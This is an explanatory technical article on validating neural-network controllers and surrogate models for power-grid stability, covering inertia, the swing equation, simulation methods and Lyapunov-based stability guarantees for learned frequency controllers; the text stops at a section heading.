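# Physics-based validation of neural-network controllers and surrogate models in power systems

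## What keeps a power grid stable, and what would neural networks do in it?

An electric power system joins generators, lines and consumers into a single circuit whose operators must keep supply and demand equal at every moment. They do this partly with controllers, which are rules that turn measurements into actions on the grid, such as changing how much power a battery injects. They also prepare for faults by simulating large numbers of possible accidents, solving the equations of the machines and lines for each one. Researchers have proposed neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters that learn a task from examples, for both kinds of work. A network can serve as a controller or as a surrogate, a fast learned model whose predictions replace those of a slower physical model inside a calculation. Physics-based validation tests these networks against the grid's equations,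 trusted simulators, hardware and recorded disturbances. A network can obey its equations perfectly even when they describe the real grid badly, so validation involves checking both the network and the equations.

### Balance, frequency and inertia

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must supply at each instant what consumers draw plus what the lines lose. Changes in frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, show whether supply matches that demand. Most of the world runs at 50 hertz (Hz), while most of the Americas and parts of Asia run at 60. Conventional power stations use synchronous generators, whose heavy rotors all turn in step across the grid and set its frequency. The rotors speed up and the frequency rises when turbines feed in more power than the grid takes out, and the frequency falls when they feed in less. Frequency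 is nearly the same across a whole grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from one node to the next and depends on the currents flowing nearby.

When a large power station fails, consumers keep drawing the same power, and for the first seconds the missing power comes from the kinetic energy of the remaining rotors, which slow down as they lose it. This stored energy is the grid's inertia. Engineers rate it by the inertia constant $H$, the energy in a machine's rotor at normal speed divided by the machine's rated power, measured in seconds. A machine with $H = 4$ s could deliver its full output for four seconds from its spin alone. Ulbig, Borsche and Andersson (2013), in *Impact of Low Rotational Inertia on Power System Stability and Operation*, give a typical range of 2 to 10 seconds, and Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*,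 give 2 to 7 seconds for typical power plants.

The swing equation relates the speed of a rotor to the gap between the power going in and the power coming out. In per-unit terms, which express power as a fraction of the machine's rating and speed as a fraction of normal speed, it reads

$$2H\,\frac{d\omega}{dt} = P_m - P_e - D(\omega - 1)$$

where $\omega$ is the rotor's speed, $t$ is time in seconds, $P_m$ is the mechanical power from the turbine, $P_e$ is the electrical power leaving for the grid, and $D$ is a damping coefficient that gathers the effects pulling the speed back to normal. The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Take a generator with $H = 3.5$ s, running at normal speed, that suddenly receives 0.08 per unit more power than it can pass on. The damping term is still zero, so the rotor at first gains 0.08/7 = 0.0114 per unit of speed per second,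 which at 50 Hz is about 0.57 Hz per second. Ulbig and colleagues warn that a deviation of more than 0.5 Hz may trip a considerable amount of generation. A rotor that kept accelerating at this rate would get there in about 0.9 seconds.

Denholm and colleagues do the same calculation for a whole grid. Thirty identical generators of 1,000 megawatts (MW), each with an inertia constant of about 4 seconds, serve 30,000 MW of demand, and one of them fails. Each of the other 29 must then supply an extra 34 MW from the energy in its spinning rotor. Frequency drops from 60 Hz at 0.26 Hz per second, and after a little under two seconds it reaches 59.5 Hz, where automatic breakers in most of the United States start cutting off customers. If the lost plant were twice as large, the grid would have about one second; if it were half as large, the grid would have more than six. The time increases disproportionately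 for smaller losses because many motors draw less power as the frequency falls, which offsets much of a small loss but very little of a large one. Primary frequency response ends the decline, as governors detect the falling speed and open the steam or water valves of the surviving plants. Inertia gives these slow valves time to open.

Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines have no rotor locked to the grid's frequency. Engineers call them inverter-based resources because they connect through inverters, power electronics that synthesise alternating current by switching thousands of times a second. Their behaviour depends on software, and they add no inertia unless programmed to imitate it. Ulbig and colleagues estimated the effect on Germany's grid in 2012, assuming an inertia constant of 6 seconds for conventional plants and zero for inverter-connected ones. The national average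 dropped to between 3 and 4 seconds when wind and sun covered much of the demand, and was below 4 seconds for 293 hours of the year. By the swing equation, halving the inertia doubles the initial rate of change of frequency for the same fault.

Denholm and colleagues think the worry about lost inertia is often overstated, because an inverter can detect a frequency deviation and change its output many times faster than a turbine's valve can move. Replacing turbines with inverters therefore lowers both the inertia a grid has and the inertia it needs. How far the lower need makes up for the lost inertia depends on how engineers write the inverters' control rule, so on a grid full of inverters that rule provides some of the stability that the turbines' spinning mass used to provide.

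### One generator on a very large grid

The simplest test case in the field is the single-machine infinite-bus system: one generator connected by a line to a grid too large for the generator to disturb. In *Nonlinear Analysis of an Improved Swing Equation* (2016) the infinite bus is a node of fixed voltage and frequency. The generator's rotor runs ahead of the grid by an angle $\delta$, which grows whenever the rotor turns faster than the grid's rhythm, and the power that crosses the connection depends on that angle:

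$$P_e = \frac{V_g V_b}{X}\,\sin\delta$$

Here $V_g$ is the generator's internal voltage, $V_b$ is the grid voltage, and $X$ is the total reactance between them, which is the opposition of the windings and line to alternating current. The rotor settles where the electrical power equals the turbine's power. With $V_g = 1.1$, $V_b = 1$ and $X = 0.5$, the maximum electrical power is 2.2 per unit. If the turbine supplies 0.7 per unit, $\sin\delta = 0.7/2.2$ and the angle is about 18.6 degrees. Doubling the reactance lowers the maximum to 1.1 per unit and increases the angle to about 39.5 degrees.

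| | $X = 0.5$ | $X = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most power the connection can carry (per unit) | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Angle at balance | 18.6° | 39.5° |
| Unused capacity at balance (per unit) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Extra power exported per radian of extra angle (per unit) | 2.1 | 0.85 |
| Frequency of small swings, with $H = 3.5$ s at 50 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 1.0 Hz |

The balance is stable because of the restoring effect in the fourth row. A rotor pushed slightly ahead exports more power than the turbine supplies, so it slows and drifts back. This effect is less than half as strong on the weaker connection, and it changes sign beyond 90 degrees. There is a second balance point at 161.4 degrees for the strong connection and 140.5 degrees for the weak one. Past that point, the rotor keeps accelerating and falls out of step.

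A fault can move a generator from the first column to the second. Suppose a line trips and the reactance jumps from 0.5 to 1.0. The heavy rotor cannot change angle instantly, so for a moment it stays at 18.6 degrees and the generator exports 0.35 per unit, half of what the turbine is feeding in. The rotor accelerates at first by 2.5 Hz per second, overshoots its new balance point at 39.5 degrees and, without damping, turns back only at about 63 degrees. This generator stays synchronized with the grid, but one that started with more power or on a line with higher reactance might not. The sine curve is nearly straight around 18.6 degrees but clearly bent by 63, so a formula tuned for small swings about the old balance point would be inaccurate for this swing.

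High reactance also makes a grid weak, meaning that a small change in current causes a large change in voltage. An extra 0.1 per unit of reactive current, the part that carries no net power, shifts the voltage by about 0.05 across a reactance of 0.5 and by about 0.1 across a reactance of 1. Engineers often measure a connection's strength by its short-circuit ratio, which is the power the grid could push into a short circuit at the plant's terminals divided by the plant's rating. In per-unit terms, it is roughly one over the grid's reactance. In *Definition and Classification of Power System Stability*, Hatziargyriou, Milanovic and colleagues (2020) report for an IEEE task force that inverter controls can start to oscillate when this ratio is below a value typically between 1.5 and 2. The oscillations come from the phase-locked loop, the software that tracks the grid's voltage wave to keep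 the inverter in step, and from the current control that works alongside it. On a weak connection the loop cannot resynchronise quickly, and high gains, which make the controls react strongly to small errors, worsen the problem. Reducing the gains can help. Because connection strength varies between sites, the same software can work well at one and oscillate at another.

### The whole grid as one set of equations

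Hatziargyriou and colleagues define power system stability as the ability to return to a balanced operating state after a disturbance, with practically the entire system still intact. To find out whether a real grid has this ability, engineers write it as a set of differential-algebraic equations. Lara, Henriquez-Auba and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Power Systems Time-domain Simulation Methods and Models*, give the standard form:

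$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x, v), \qquad 0 = I(x, v) - Y v$$

The list $x$ holds the internal states of all the devices, such as rotor angles, rotor speeds and the stored values inside controllers, and $v$ holds the voltages at all the nodes. $F$ contains the device equations, including the swing equation. $I$ is the current each device injects, and $Y$, the admittance matrix, records how readily current flows between each pair of nodes. The differential part determines how each device changes from its present state. The algebraic part requires that, at every node and every instant, the current coming in from devices equals the current the lines carry away. Devices affect one another only through this algebraic part. When a battery raises its current, voltages across the network shift until the currents balance again, which changes the voltage at every other device's terminals. The sine formula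 for the single generator is the smallest case of these equations, with the algebraic part already solved by hand.

The algebraic part is an approximation. The current in a real line takes time to change, so the full equation for a line contains a derivative term. Lara and colleagues point out that at 50 or 60 Hz the factor in front of this derivative is about a thousandth in most systems. Setting it to zero makes the equation algebraic, as though the network settled instantly. The resulting error grows with the speed of the event relative to the grid frequency. For rotor swings of around 2 Hz it is about 3 percent, which engineers accept. Lara and colleagues advise against using such models for control interactions or oscillations above 10 Hz.

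The two standard kinds of simulation differ mainly in whether they make this approximation. Phasor simulation, also known as RMS simulation, replaces each voltage and current with a phasor, the size and timing of a wave whose frequency stays close to normal, and follows only the slow changes in these two numbers. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation keeps the derivative terms and computes the waveforms themselves, usually for all three phases of the supply. This requires much shorter time steps, typically some tens of microseconds, whereas a phasor program can use steps of several milliseconds. Simulating ten seconds of grid time takes 200,000 steps of 50 microseconds in an EMT program, compared with 2,000 steps of 5 milliseconds in a phasor program.

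The phasor approximation was usually good enough for a grid of synchronous generators, since the phenomena of interest took from a good fraction of a second to minutes. Inverter controls are faster. Hatziargyriou and colleagues report that they work on scales from a few microseconds to several milliseconds, which phasor models leave out. This speed allows a battery to correct a frequency drop before a valve has moved, but it pushes engineers towards the slower simulation. It also produces stiff equations, which combine very fast and very slow motions. The simple stepping methods in most phasor programs have difficulty with stiff systems, and the more robust methods must solve a large set of simultaneous equations at every step.

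Each step is also slow to compute. Ventura Nadal, Bakhshizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Accelerating Electromagnetic Transient Stability Assessment*, observe that EMT programs solve the electrical network very efficiently but spend most of their time on the inverters' control systems, which contain nonlinear feedback loops. A program can iterate until such a loop is consistent, which is slow, or break the loop by feeding back the value from the previous step. The second method is fast but less accurate, and it can make a physically stable system appear unstable in the simulation. Operators meanwhile need more runs than before, because wind and solar output varies and each pattern of output is another case to check.

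### Four jobs for a neural network

Neural networks could enter this picture in at least four places, which differ in how close they come to moving real power.

A forecaster predicts a quantity such as demand, wind output or battery charge, and people or other programs decide what to do with the number. Learned forecasters are in everyday use. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the operator, which manages about 90 percent of the Texas load, runs two of them in real time, one for the state of charge of the grid's batteries and one for large flexible loads. Most of the models in these tools are ensembles of decision trees and similar methods, not neural networks. A long short-term memory network, a type of neural network suited to sequential data, supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions. In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing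 a second project, to catch faulty input data behind odd market prices.

A dispatch proxy predicts the generator outputs that an optimisation program would choose, which are the cheapest ones that meet demand without overloading a line, even if a piece of equipment then fails. ERCOT's program takes so long to run that staff have to limit the cases they study in real time. ERCOT's plans list machine learning as something that may speed this up, but ERCOT calls the list preliminary and was not using a dispatch proxy.

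Surrogate models for simulation are also still at the research stage, though the research is active. Ventura Nadal and colleagues replaced one component of a wind turbine model, its phase-locked loop, with a physics-informed neural network (PINN), a network trained to satisfy known equations as well as to fit data. The network takes the length of the time step, the present voltages and the loop's previous state, and returns the loop's next state directly, without iteration. The whole simulation ran four to six times faster, but they caution that the outputs quickly become inaccurate outside the range of inputs used in training. PINNSim, a related project with European funding, aims for a simulator up to 100 times faster than commercial ones, which would cut a stability assessment from two days to 30 minutes, according to its entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research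 projects. That figure is an objective in a grant proposal, and the measured speedup so far is four to six times.

Of the uses of neural networks in a grid, controllers act most directly on the hardware and seem furthest from deployment. ERCOT lists frequency and voltage control among the possible uses of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, but neither is among its current tools or the potential applications it identified for itself. It attributes the slow adoption of machine learning partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do, and reliability rules also restrict its use of cloud computing. ERCOT is one operator and its review is more than a year old, so others may have gone further.

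Surveys of researchers can give a different impression. Yin, She and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework*, asked 52 people in the field where they had applied AI. Forecasting and "grid operation and stability" tied for first, with 23 mentions each. But fewer than one in five respondents were industry engineers, and the question covered projects of any kind, so a student's simulation counted the same as a tool in a control room.

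The teaching examples that Yin and colleagues published alongside the survey are representative of early work on these tasks and show how to interpret its results. One neural network schedules a battery and cuts a day's electricity cost from $191.58 to $180.19. It was trained on a single synthetic day and the saving was measured on that same day, so the result shows that the code works but not how the network would perform on other days. Another predicts voltages and line flows in a five-node power grid. Its best voltage error is below 0.001 per unit, but four of the five voltages are fixed in advance. The line flows do have to be predicted, and the average error for active power is about 14 MW over a range of roughly ±240 MW. Yin and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

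### Verification and validation

Two kinds of test apply to all four jobs. Verification checks a learned model against a reference model or a stated requirement, for example that no voltage leaves its permitted band. Validation checks a model against recorded or measured behaviour. Papers don't always use the words this way. Ventura Nadal and colleagues write that they validate their results with PSCAD, a commercial EMT program, but the comparison is a verification because PSCAD is itself a set of equations. Lara and colleagues want inverter models "verified against equipment behavior" before they are built into simulation software, which is validation by the definitions above.

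Tests against recordings and tests against a model can't replace each other. Recordings contain only faults that have happened, so a controller's response to any other fault has to be checked against a model. But comparison with a model can't reveal what the model leaves out. For the grid of thirty generators, Denholm and colleagues found that frequency took 1.8 seconds to reach the level at which customers lose power when they counted only the generators' inertia, and 2.2 seconds when they added the response of motors and other loads. They also note that engineers in the United States have a poor understanding of how large the loads' damping is. A surrogate trained on a simulator that omits the loads' response could match the simulator exactly, pass every verification and still be wrong by 0.4 seconds, nearly a fifth of the time available to stop the fall in frequency. More training on the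 same simulator would not reduce the error. To find it, someone would have to compare the surrogate with a recording of a real power-station failure, such as those from phasor measurement units, time-stamped sensors that record the grid's voltages and currents many times a second.

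## Why can a neural controller that trained well make a grid unstable?

A neural controller can do well on every training case and still fail once it runs freely, because its errors affect its later inputs. The power it injects changes the grid's frequency, which it then measures to decide how much power to inject next, so a small mistake can grow each time round the loop. A surrogate's error stays inside a calculation, where an engineer may still catch it. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (Cui, Jiang and Zhang, 2020) gives an early example in which two sets of neural controllers were trained and only one kept the grid stable.

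### Two converged losses, one stable grid

The study used the IEEE 39-bus system, a standard model of the New England grid with 39 nodes and 10 generators. Each generator's node also had an inverter-based resource, such as a battery, and a small neural network set that resource's power using only the local frequency's deviation from normal. The neural networks did not communicate with each other, because much of today's grid lacks links fast and reliable enough for this kind of control.

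Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a simulated grid. Each run started from a small random disturbance, with angles within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and frequencies within 0.1 Hz of normal, and lasted 200 steps of 0.01 seconds. The loss, which training tries to reduce, combined the largest frequency deviation at each generator with a small penalty for the power used. Training updated the networks 600 times, using 800 runs each time, for a total of 480,000 two-second runs, or about eleven days of grid time.

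Cui and colleagues trained one set of neural-network controllers under a rule that guarantees stability, and another set that could take any shape and was guided only by the loss. Both losses fell and levelled off, although the constrained networks got there sooner and ended lower. When the researchers ran the controllers, the constrained set damped the disturbance, while the unconstrained set drove the generators' angles and frequencies into very large oscillations. The loss alone did not prevent instability here, though the researchers had considered that it might, because an unstable controller makes some runs blow up and the high loss on those runs should steer training away from it.

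### How a two-second run can hide an instability

Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to training on a finite sample of trajectories, since stability depends on every trajectory from every starting point, for as long as it lasts. They do not trace the oscillations to a particular flaw in the learned curve, but a calculation with the swing equation makes it plausible that two seconds would be too short to reveal one.

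If the learned curve slopes the wrong way over some range of frequencies, the inverter injects more power as the frequency rises, which works against the natural damping of the generator and the loads. If the net damping is −2 per unit, the swings of a generator with an inertia constant of 3.5 seconds grow by a factor of $e^{t/7}$. A swing of 0.05 Hz reaches only 0.067 Hz by the end of a two-second training run. This raises the loss a little, and lower losses in other runs can offset it. After 20 seconds the same swing would reach 0.87 Hz, if the curve kept sloping the wrong way that far out.

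A common remedy is a soft penalty, a term in the training objective that penalizes any state outside a permitted range. It discourages violations only in the situations that arise during training. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) compares two networks on frequency regulation. The network trained with soft penalties was safe during training but violated its limits in testing. The other network, whose structure ruled out violations, stayed within the limits from the same starting conditions and under the same disturbances.

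In *Learning to control in power systems*, Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) used taxonomies from AI safety research to examine four concrete safety problems of learned grid control in two case studies, one on frequency regulation and one on distribution network control. In their guidelines, they ask engineers to make safety risks "a central tenet of design".

The 2020 experiment doesn't show that every unconstrained network fails. The unconstrained networks also had a different internal layout from the constrained ones. Cui and colleagues say they tested the controllers in simulations with a more detailed generator model than the one used in training, so the change of model may have contributed to the oscillations.

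### Droop control and the energy argument

The remedy starts from droop control, the rule by which governors on conventional plants change power in proportion to the frequency deviation. With a droop of 5 percent, a plant would change its output by its entire rating if the frequency moved by 5 percent, so a fall of 0.5 Hz on a 50 Hz grid raises its output by 20 percent of its rating. If $\omega$ now stands for the deviation from normal speed and $u$ for the power that an inverter withholds or absorbs, the rule is $u = k\omega$ with $k = 20$. Inverters can follow almost any curve instead of this straight line, and a well-chosen curve can hold the frequency equally well with less power. Cui and colleagues needed to know which curves are safe.

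They used a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that proves a system settles if it always falls. For a single generator connected to a very large grid, such a function is

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}M\omega^2 + P_{\max}(\cos\delta^* - \cos\delta) - P_m(\delta - \delta^*)$$

where $M$ is proportional to the inertia constant, $\delta^*$ is the value of the rotor angle $\delta$ at which power balances, and $P_{\max}$ is the most power the connection can carry. The first term is the kinetic energy of the deviation. The rest is a potential energy that is lowest at the balance angle, like the height of a ball in a bowl. Differentiating $V$ and inserting the swing equation makes the sine terms cancel, which leaves

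$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -D\omega^2 - \omega\,u(\omega)$$

Damping always removes energy. The controller also removes energy if $u$ has the same sign as $\omega$, so that it withholds power when the frequency is high and injects power when the frequency is low. If the signs are opposite, the controller adds energy to the swing.

When a line trips and weakens the generator's connection, its balance angle moves from 18.6 to 39.5 degrees. Just after the trip, $V$ is 0.062 (in per-unit power times radians). The rim of the bowl is at 140.5 degrees, where $V$ is 0.464. Since $V$ can't rise, the generator can't reach the rim and stays in step with the grid. We can conclude this without simulation for every controller whose response has the right sign.

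A whole grid needs a stronger condition. After a lasting change of load, controllers of this type hold the frequency near normal without restoring it, so the generators settle at a common deviation $\omega^*$ that is usually not zero. The energy has to fall towards that point wherever it lies, and the controller at generator $i$ contributes

$$-(\omega_i - \omega^*)\,\big(u_i(\omega_i) - u_i(\omega^*)\big)$$

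to its rate of change. This can't be positive if $u_i$ never decreases as the frequency rises. Cui and colleagues therefore require a response that rises with the frequency deviation, and they make it pass through zero so that the controller does nothing at normal frequency.

At the instant a swing reverses, $\omega$ is zero and the energy stops falling, although the angle is still out of balance. Cui and colleagues add a small term to $V$ that multiplies the power imbalance by the frequency deviation. They show that $dV/dt \le -cV$ then holds for some positive constant $c$, so disturbances die out exponentially. The result does not depend on the inertia of the generators, the strength of the lines or the layout of the network.

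### A network that can only rise

An ordinary neural network may rise in one place and fall in another, so Cui and colleagues built one that cannot fall. They used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. For positive deviations the controller is

$$f^+(\omega) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j\,\max(\omega + b_j,\,0)$$

with $b_1 = 0$ and each later $b_j$ no higher than the one before, so that the units switch on one after another as the deviation grows. Once the first $l$ units are on, the slope of the curve is $q_1 + \dots + q_l$, and the curve never falls if every one of these running sums is at least zero. A curve with slopes of 20, then 5, then 40 needs the weights 20, −15 and 35. A single weight may be negative as long as the running total isn't. A mirror-image sum handles negative deviations, and a final clip keeps the output within the inverter's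 power limits.

Training can't break the rule because it adjusts the slopes of the pieces, which the program keeps at zero or above, and the program computes the weights as differences between those slopes. Cui and colleagues also prove that with enough units the network can match any smooth, bounded, rising curve through zero as closely as desired. The constraint does exclude some curves that would be stable, since natural damping can compensate for a mild downward slope. By the theorem, any network of this form is stable, even with random weights, so training affects only how well it performs.

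The trained controllers' loss, averaged over random starts with frequency deviations of up to 0.15 Hz, was about 11.4 percent lower than that of droop controllers whose slopes Cui and colleagues had optimised for the same objective. The loss combines frequency deviation and control effort, so the frequency didn't necessarily dip 11.4 percent less. When the load at one node rose by 0.05 per unit, both types of controller allowed about the same maximum deviation, but the neural ones used much less power.

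The training method mattered too. Cui and colleagues wrote the grid's equations into a recurrent network, a type that carries its state from one step to the next, so that a program could calculate how each weight affected the loss through all 200 steps. Training took 1,080 seconds, compared with 4,206 seconds for a generic reinforcement learning method using networks with the same rising shape. The generic method's controllers also allowed larger deviations and more oscillation. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it guarantees only that the grid eventually settles.

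### The premises of the proof

In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2022) extended the rising-curve idea to controllers that also return the frequency to exactly normal. They assume that lines have no resistance, voltages are constant, reactive power does not affect the voltages, and equilibrium angles at connected nodes differ by less than 90 degrees. These assumptions are standard in studies of frequency control on transmission networks, and the 2020 proof relies on much the same ones.

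The assumption that lines have no resistance is hard to remove. On a lossless line, all the power that leaves one end arrives at the other, so the sine terms cancel in the energy calculation. Resistance adds terms in the cosine of the angle difference, which have the same sign at both ends and do not cancel. No one has a general energy formula for that case. Cui and Zhang (2021), in *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability*, trained a neural network to serve as a Lyapunov function in place of the missing formula, and penalised the controller whenever the function failed to fall fast enough. The learned function met the main conditions at 99.9 percent of the states they sampled. A proof would have to cover every state in the region, and they left that for future work.

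Their experiment included a controller trained without the penalty. Its average cost looked good, about 14 percent below that of linear droop, compared with 19 percent below for the controller trained with the penalty. But in a run that began off balance and lost two lines after six seconds, the grid diverged under the first controller. The other controller brought the grid back to a steady state within two seconds after the lines were lost. Cui and Zhang describe both controllers as having the rising stacked-ReLU shape, so the shape alone seems not to have been enough on a grid with power losses. The power losses may not be the whole cause, because starting angles in training ranged up to one radian either side of zero, so two connected generators could begin more than 90 degrees apart.

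In the doctoral dissertation *Structured Control and Learning for Sustainable Power Systems*, Cui (2024) recovered a guarantee for lossy lines by analysing the nodes and lines as separate modules. The guarantee holds only if the damping at the nodes exceeds a certain bound. In a simulation with less damping, the nodes drifted away from their set points.

Assuming constant voltage works fairly well for a small disturbance on a strong grid but poorly during a fault, because the power a connection can carry is proportional to the voltage at each end. For the generator on the weakened line, a 10 percent sag at one end lowers the rim of the energy function's bowl from 0.46 to 0.30, so the function changes shape while the generator is still swinging. *Power System CBFs*, a 2026 paper on methods that keep a controlled grid inside a safe set, notes that some models make a related simplification by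 eliminating the algebraic power-flow constraints, the equations that link the devices to one another.

When a neural network controls voltage directly, a rising control curve isn't enough for stability, even in theory. Cui's dissertation requires the curve's slope to be positive and also below a ceiling set by the grid's reactance. If a controller at a single node corrects its reactive power in steps, each $k$ times the voltage error, then each step moves the voltage by $kX$ times the error, where $k$ is the slope and $X$ is the reactance. Once $kX$ exceeds 2, every correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, so the error grows. The slope must therefore stay below 4 on a connection with a reactance of 0.5, and below 2 on a weaker one with a reactance of 1. In her simulations, a neural network trained without the ceiling again produced unstable voltages.

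The proof also describes each generator by only its angle and speed. For their simulations, Cui and colleagues used sixth-order machines, which add the electrical transients in the windings, together with turbine governors and the phase-locked loops through which inverters measure frequency. The constrained controllers remained stable. This is useful evidence that the rule can work on a more detailed model than the theorem's, at least for a load step of 0.05 per unit and starting deviations of up to 0.15 Hz, but it doesn't extend the theorem to that model. The tests were a finite number of simulated runs, and the same kind of evidence had failed to reveal the instability of the unconstrained controllers during training.

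Cui and colleagues state the theorem too broadly. It covers every starting point at which connected generators differ in angle by less than 90 degrees, whatever their speeds, but they show that the energy falls only while the angles stay within that range, and a generator that is moving fast enough will leave it. The generator on the weakened line, at 80 degrees and running 0.83 Hz too fast, has enough energy to pass the rim at 140.5 degrees unless the damping and the controller remove it on the way. The argument is sound for starting points with too little energy to reach the 90-degree boundary. The example fault is one of them, since it begins with an energy of 0.062 and the boundary is at 0.232, but a severe fault may not be.

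Finally, the controller in the proof responds instantly. A real inverter has to measure the frequency, compute a command and change its current. Suppose that its response arrives $\tau$ seconds late, and ignore damping and the rest of the grid. The deviation then follows $2H\,d\omega/dt = -k\,\omega(t-\tau)$, and it dies out only if $\tau < \pi H/k$. For an inverter with the same rating as the generator, the longest tolerable delays are:

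| Slope of the response | $H = 3.5$ s | $H = 1$ s |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 20$ (5 percent droop) | 0.55 s | 0.16 s |
| $k = 50$ (2 percent droop) | 0.22 s | 0.06 s |
| $k = 100$ (1 percent droop) | 0.11 s | 0.03 s |

These responses all rise with frequency and pass through zero, so they satisfy the theorem. Only the loss function's penalty on power limits the slope of the learned curves, and where a curve is steep, even a short delay can make a grid with little inertia unstable. The phase-locked loops in the 2020 simulations introduce some lag, but those tests cover only the delay that these loops happened to produce.

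A stable grid can still exceed its limits before it settles. If the frequency falls far enough for breakers to disconnect customers and then recovers, the grid is stable, as the theorem guarantees, but those customers have lost power. Yuan, Zhao and Cortés (2022) therefore derive conditions for both the stability of the grid and the safety of its frequency during the transient in *Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Transient Frequency Control with Stability and Safety Guarantees*.

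### Stability methods since 2025

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee or a smaller model. In *Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the lossless assumption unrealistic and use no model of the grid's dynamics. Their method is based on dissipativity, which generalises the Lyapunov idea to a system with an outside input. A system is dissipative if the energy it stores never grows by more than the input supplies. If a controller always chooses the input that supplies the least energy, and that amount is negative, the stored energy must fall.

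Wang and colleagues train neural networks on simulated data to find suitable formulas for the stored energy and the supply. For their smaller test they recorded 2,000 one-second trajectories of an inverter programmed to imitate a generator. The inverter lost step with the grid after a 0.23-second fault when it had no extra control, but the learned controller prevented this. Results were similar with four such inverters. But the training only penalises violations of the energy conditions at the sampled points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they must run the finished controller to check whether it stabilises the system, as was already necessary in 2020. They also train on the grid as it stands after one particular fault, and a central computer needs the angle and frequency of every inverter.

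*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (Kamal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural controller trained with a stability certificate. The controller lets wind turbines support a small grid by briefly drawing on the energy of their spinning blades. An optimisation program first computes good responses to many sudden loads, and a neural network learns to imitate them. A matrix inequality forces the network to have a Lyapunov function, and training finds this function along with the weights. The inequality bounds how far the network's nonlinear units can depart from straight lines, so the certificate covers every response the units can produce.

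They also report a small replica of the 2020 failure. A linear controller that imitated the program's response to one disturbance kept the frequency above its limit at the first dip, as intended, but then let it diverge. The same type of controller settled when its training included a stability condition. Even a controller without a neural network can therefore meet its stated target and be unstable a few seconds later.

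The certificate applies to a linear model with four variables: the speed of a diesel generator, its mechanical power, its valve position and the speed of the wind turbine. It doesn't cover the frequency limit. Whether the controller keeps the frequency within that limit depends on how well the network imitates the optimisation program, and in tests on the reduced model some trajectories slightly crossed it. Kamal and colleagues then ran the controller in an electromagnetic transient simulation of a 33-node microgrid whose diesel generators have an inertia constant of only 1 second. After a sudden imbalance of 0.75 MW, the frequency fell to about 59.35 Hz without the controller and to about 59.5 Hz, the limit, with it. They also had to force small outputs to zero, because the trained network did not output exactly zero when nothing was wrong. The stacked-ReLU design outputs exactly zero in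 that case by construction.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, returned to the 39-bus system with much larger disturbances and no stability proof. They report that in their group's earlier work, networks that imitated a central controller with low error could not stabilise the grid when every generator ran its own network. Those networks succeeded only when the high-inertia generators did most of the controlling. The new method trains the networks on the behaviour of the whole grid after a fault. Each network receives its own generator's frequency and angle, its own last command, and the frequencies of the two generators with the strongest electrical connection to its own. In the federated step, a program periodically averages the networks' weights, and each network then adapts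 again to its own generator.

The learned controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, which covered eight faults with three clearing times each. Three of the faults had not appeared in training. The average time to stability was 12 seconds, against 43 seconds for a central controller that Al-Refai and colleagues used as a benchmark. However, they defined stability loosely, counting a trial as stable once every generator had stayed within 0.01 per unit of normal speed for 0.2 seconds. On a 60 Hz grid, that allows a deviation of 0.6 Hz, which is more than the deviation at which most of the United States starts to disconnect customers. The test grid also obeys the same swing equations as the training grid. Al-Refai and colleagues timed the networks' computation at 0.056 milliseconds each, but left communication delays, lost data and corrupted measurements for future work, although each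 controller depends on measurements from two other plants.

### A physics-derived rule that failed every trial

One result in the same paper seems to count against physics-based control. Besides the central benchmark, Al-Refai and colleagues tested a decentralised version with no neural network, and it failed in all 24 trials. After one fault, the oscillations between generators grew and rotor angles passed 120 degrees.

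Both versions come from feedback linearisation, which uses the swing equation to cancel the troublesome terms and replace them with simple ones. The central controller calculates the net power accelerating each rotor, cancels it, and adds a term that pulls the rotor back towards normal speed and the desired angle. It stabilised every trial, but after one fault it required more than 6 per unit of control power at a single generator, far above the 0.5 per unit limit on the learned controllers. Cancelling the accelerating power requires measurements from the whole grid, so the decentralised version, which failed, omits that step and keeps only the term that pulls the rotor back.

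The failure is still surprising, because the fragment resembles the rules that Cui and colleagues proved safe. It combines a droop response, which rises with the frequency deviation and is zero at normal speed, with a spring-like term in the angle. On a lossless grid, the spring only adds a bowl-shaped term to the energy function, and the energy still can't grow. Al-Refai and colleagues blame the missing information about neighbouring generators and write that "no gain-tuning compensates" for it, but they report no trials with different gains. Their grid model, unlike the one in the 2020 proof, includes the cosine terms that come from resistance, which can add energy to a swing. That makes losses a likely cause, though weak gains or a poor choice of target angle after the line trips could also have contributed. Repeating the 24 trials with zero resistance would help separate these explanations,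 because losses could not be the reason if the oscillations still grew.

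## Can a neural network be proved to respect the grid's limits for every input?

The stability proofs for neural controllers concern what happens over time after a disturbance. A dispatch proxy only predicts one set of generator settings at a time, so the question is the simpler one of whether any pattern of demand would make its settings break one of the grid's limits. Verification software can determine this exactly for small neural networks, and for larger ones it can compute a guaranteed upper bound on the worst violation. On grids with hundreds of nodes, most of the bounds proved so far are too high to be useful in operation.

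### The limits, and why average error misses them

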